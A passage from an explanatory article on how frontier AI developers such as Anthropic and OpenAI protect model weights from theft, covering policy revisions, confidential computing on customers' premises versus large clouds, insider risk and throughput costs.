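Version 2.2 is no longer in force. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has applied since 8 July. Under it, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections and to describe them in regular risk reports. This version has no list of attackers that Anthropic promises to stop.

The rewrite removed the disputed sentence without clarifying which side had read it correctly. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report still lists corporate espionage among the threats the protections are aimed at, and still excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality.

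For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level at which RAND's benchmarks first include confidential computing. It says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. The recommendation for AI that automates research makes an exception for companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, which would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This exception could cover some hosts. For example, Google hosts Claude and develops frontier models, so if it joined such a regime, Anthropic could meet the recommendation without hiding its weights from Google.

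### Why documented weight protection is commoner on customers' premises

The public record fits a pattern in which developers promise to protect weights on customers' premises and say little about doing so in the large clouds, but the record is small. The two named cases on customers' premises, Gemini and SpaceXAI, come from the same announcement, and neither was a finished product in May 2026. What gets published is also biased, because confidential computing is a selling point when a developer ships a model to customers, while a developer and a cloud provider may both prefer to keep a private arrangement secret.

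Even so, a developer might have good reasons to insist on the protection at customers' sites first. It may have hundreds of such customers, many with few security staff, and it cannot inspect them all. It has only a few large cloud providers, and can negotiate access, logging and audits with each one. A contract doesn't prevent theft, but it gives a provider a great deal to lose. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so stealing Claude would damage their investment. These incentives would matter much less if a government secretly ordered the theft.

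When Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, it gave one reason in writing for accepting some risk from insiders. It argued that the dangers it was guarding against came from many people using an unguarded model, for example to make biological weapons, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) was more likely to cause that than a stolen copy. This argument is reasonable for small terrorist groups, but it applies less well to a rival company or a state, which could use the stolen weights itself.

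The hardware also arrived after the developers had built large services on unprotected machines. Corvex reported production use of encrypted NVLink only in March 2026, and support for Grace Blackwell racks followed in October. Moving the existing services would mean changing the inference software, the key service and how engineers find faults.

The slowdown matters more to a developer that is short of GPUs than the small added cost per token suggests. If a service needs 100,000 GPUs and confidential mode reduces throughput by 4%, it needs about 4,200 more to handle the same traffic. The block on direct transfers between GPUs and network cards also affects large services most, while a customer running one model on a few servers would hardly notice it.

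Microsoft, OpenAI's longest-standing host, has rights to OpenAI's models and products, including the weights, until 2032 under terms the two companies announced in October 2025. Hiding the weights from Microsoft as a company would therefore achieve little while those terms last. Confidential computing could still protect them from a rogue Microsoft administrator or an intruder in its hypervisor. OpenAI also runs its models on Google Cloud and other providers that do not have Microsoft's rights.
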